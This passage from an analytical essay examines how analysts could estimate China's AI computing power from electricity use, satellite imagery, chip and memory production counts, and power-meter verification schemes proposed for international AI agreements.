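Manufacturing provides a better reason for doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If they are right, a secret Chinese chip would have to come from a known factory and take up capacity that could have gone to Huawei or another company. An estimate based on factory capacity would include the secret chips, though it might misidentify them, while an estimate based on Huawei's sales would miss them. A secret chip from the same production lines would also have similar transistors, so it is unlikely to be many times as efficient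 as Huawei's, although designing it for one narrow task could make it somewhat more efficient.

Foreign chips are the other possible source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that even classified government programs probably obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point in the supply chain. This is plausible for chips bought in bulk from Nvidia's distributors, but less reassuring about domestic chips, because the Chinese government could withhold the factories' records.

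A secret program could still be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. With Blackwell chips, a site at the top of that range would need about 83 megawatts of IT power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a government might power such a site without using the grid.

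A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add only about 6 percent to the 1.6 million that Huawei's chips alone may provide by the end of 2026. But it would exceed the current computing power of Horinger, which is among the largest AI sites Epoch AI has found in China. Secret chips are therefore a serious problem for judging whether the Chinese military could train a large model unobserved, though they matter little to an estimate of the national total.

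The choice of number format can cause an error about as large as the choice of chip. According to *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, Bernstein estimates that China has about 5 zettaflops of AI computing power (5 × 10²¹ operations per second) and the United States about 35. China's total would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the estimate counts 8-bit operations, but 5 million if it counts 16-bit operations, because an H100 performs half as many of those per second.

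*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Strider and SCSP, 2025), by an intelligence company and an American think tank, reports a Chinese goal of 105 exaflops of AI computing power for 2025. If these are 8-bit operations, the goal is 53,000 H100-equivalents, less than Horinger alone has now, so planners probably meant a format with more bits. Whoever publishes a figure can state the format, whereas the choice of machine inside a closed plant is hard for outsiders to see.

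Better algorithms, by contrast, would leave an estimate of a site's computing power correct but make it a poor guide to what the site can do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep lowering the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, a site with unchanged chips can train three such models in the time it used to take to train one.

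Nuclear weapons went through a milder version of this change. A typical modern uranium weapon needs less than half as much HEU as the Hiroshima bomb, so a given stock is now enough for roughly two or three times as many weapons. Improvements in algorithms may exceed that factor, and outsiders cannot observe them by looking at buildings or counting chips.

### What a power reading can establish

Electricity use is most reliable for setting an upper limit on a site's computing power. An analyst calculates this limit by multiplying the site's IT power by the efficiency of the best chip it could contain. Assuming Blackwell chips, the upper limit for Horinger is 204,000 H100-equivalents at its current power, or 343,000 if every finished building ran at its full cooling capacity of 286 megawatts.

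A similar ceiling would have been nearly useless in the Soviet case. The most efficient centrifuge in the 1964 American study used about 260 kWh per SWU. At that rate, the 910 megawatts that Novouralsk drew in 1959 could have produced almost 31 million SWU a year, more than all four Soviet plants together ever achieved. This limit would have been valid, but over nine times the estimate for diffusion at American efficiency. The ceiling for chips is more useful because their efficiency varies less.

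The ceiling needs regular updating, however. If even half of Nvidia's claimed gain for Rubin applied to 8-bit work, the ceiling for Horinger would rise to about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts who kept basing the ceiling on Blackwell after Rubin chips had reached China would repeat the centrifuge error, because the true value could exceed their limit.

Electricity use sets only a very loose upper limit on computing power for China as a whole. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns that electricity consumption is not the same as AI computing capacity and puts data centers at 1.68 percent of China's electricity use. If the country uses about 10 trillion kWh a year, its data centers draw an average of 19 gigawatts, or about 14 gigawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. If they held only Blackwell chips, they would provide over 16 million H100-equivalents.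 That is ten times the estimate for Huawei's chips, largely because most data centers run ordinary servers. The calculation also misses chips that were switched off for part of the year, which draw no power while off but still add to peak computing capacity.

Power and cooling can also reveal undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance can detect data centers as small as about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100 chips. A data center of that size can fit into 2,000 square meters but needs a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This equipment looks odd on such a small building, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

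A one-megawatt data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A data center a tenth that size fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Only four sites were smaller, so the exact limit is uncertain.

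Electricity records have the same weakness for small sites. More efficient chips make it worse, because a site just under 10 megawatts can hold more computing power every year. At 40 percent growth a year, the amount doubles about every two years. Even a large, steady load doesn't prove that a site is used for AI, since American cryptocurrency mines can draw up to 500 megawatts each.

A third use is to test an operator's declaration. If a company declared 50,000 Ascend 910C chips, or 38,000 H100-equivalents, the chips would need about 79 megawatts of IT power at Horinger's efficiency, and the whole site would need about 111 megawatts at a PUE of 1.4. A meter reading of 160 megawatts would contradict the declaration, because nearly 50 megawatts would have no declared use.

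A reading of 111 megawatts would not confirm the company's declaration, because the same power could supply Blackwell chips equivalent to 95,000 H100s, two and a half times the declared amount. Estimates of Soviet enrichment had the same problem, since centrifuges could enrich more uranium with the same electricity. Avoiding this error requires evidence about the chips themselves.

### Counting chips and memory

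Analysts can also estimate computing power from chip production. They work out how many silicon dies the factories can make, subtract the defective ones, divide by the number of dies in each chip and multiply by the chip's performance. They don't need to see any data centers to do this.

The earlier estimate of 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Huawei's chips illustrates what such a count adds. At Horinger's efficiency, the chips sold by March 2026 need about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power, assuming that a 910B draws half as much as a 910C. The chips that Huawei sells in the rest of the year would need another 1.4 to 2.4 gigawatts, depending on how many are 950s. The total would be 3.1 to 4.2 gigawatts.

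Suppose a survey found that Chinese AI data centers had 5 gigawatts of IT power, a figure invented for this example. The table compares what an analyst could conclude with and without the chip count.

| Evidence | Lowest total, H100-equivalents | Highest total, H100-equivalents | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power alone | 1.4 million (all 950DT) | 6.0 million (all Blackwell) | 4.3 |
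| Power and Huawei chip count | 1.8 million | 3.9 million | 2.1 |

Counting Huawei's chips narrows the range because those chips use most of the power. Only 0.8 to 1.9 gigawatts remain for other chips, including any Blackwell chips. The calculation treats the Huawei count as exact, so the real range would be somewhat wider.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the main dies and supplies them with data, provides a further check. Each AI chip needs a fixed number of HBM stacks, so the scarcer component limits production. For example, if each chip needs eight stacks, eight million stacks are enough for only a million chips, even if factories make dies for 1.5 million. A shortage of that size would cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 590,000.

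Koopmanschap and Barten count only three companies that produce HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. These companies' sales records could help set an upper limit on estimates of Chinese chip production. But the records do not cover smuggled memory resold by third parties or memory made by Chinese companies. As Chinese memory production grows, the limit will depend more on estimates of what happens inside Chinese factories.

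A second estimate helps only if it does not depend on the same assumption as the first. Suppose each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If their errors are independent, their geometric mean is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.3. If both also use an efficiency figure that is itself uncertain by a factor of 2, the mean is uncertain by a factor of 2.1, however closely the two estimates agree.

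Horinger is an example. Because Epoch AI inferred the site's chips from Huawei's sales, its estimate for the site cannot independently check a national total based on the same sales. If the buildings held smuggled Nvidia chips, both the site estimate and the national total would be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

Epoch AI's work on smuggling is a better model. Its researchers make one estimate from evidence, such as indictments, that chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains, and another from the number of vendors in China and how many chips they sell. They reason that smugglers must both divert and resell every chip, so the two estimates should agree. They acknowledge that some sources cover both steps, which makes the estimates less independent. The reasoning would also fail for chips that a government agency diverted for its own use, because those chips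 would never be resold.

### Power meters in verification proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for checking whether countries keep to an agreement on AI. Five of them, including *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), would monitor electricity consumption to find hidden data centers, and six would use satellites. Scher and colleagues like electricity data partly because governments regard it as less sensitive than other intelligence and can share it more readily. They also think it unlikely that buried lines currently power any large data center.

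*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting power meters inside known data centers. The meters belong to one of six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

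In the sensor layer, an operator declares what its chips have computed, and inspectors rerun parts of that work on secure computers to check the declaration. They then add up the declared computation and compare it with what the site could have done, which they estimate partly from its power use. A large shortfall would suggest undeclared work.

Checking declared computation against metered power depends on knowing which chips a site holds. A site with 38,000 H100-equivalents running at 30 percent utilization performs about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the operator declares that amount and the meter reads 111 megawatts, the declaration appears consistent with the power use. But if the site holds Blackwell chips, it could perform 14.6 × 10²⁵ operations on the same power, leaving 8.8 × 10²⁵ undeclared. Baker and colleagues list predicting a site's utilization and power use from its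 workload and equipment as an unsolved research problem. Even a perfect solution would need a correct list of the equipment, which inspectors could obtain by examining the chips.

Recent work suggests that a power meter could also show what kind of work a site is doing. During most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, a cycle that repeats about once a second. Power rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this cycle at a meter for the whole facility. Heat and slow components make the cycle's frequency drift, and a search for one fixed frequency can lose it, so the method tracks the most likely path of the frequency over time.

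In simulations where the operator claimed to be running inference but did nothing to disguise the training, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of calculation per cycle worked, concealing up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, metering still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, hiding this way took 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

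Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated power data, and other loads with a similar rhythm can trigger false detections. It also requires a meter that the operator can't tamper with, so satellite photographs are not enough. Within those limits, the method provides information that US analysts could not have obtained from the steady load of a diffusion plant. It does not identify the chips or measure how much computation they perform. It also does not show whether the training is allowed, since, as War on the Rocks points out, the same cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs.

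Tracking chips from the factory to the data center would deal with the efficiency problem more directly, because inspectors would know what each building contained. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible while so few companies can make the most advanced chips and memory. If it worked, the only chips inspectors would need to look for at hidden sites would be those made before the agreement began. In China, tracking would depend on access to Chinese factories, including those that supply Huawei.

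Talks between the two governments have not gone nearly that far. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two sides to discuss comprehensive AI governance. After the presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
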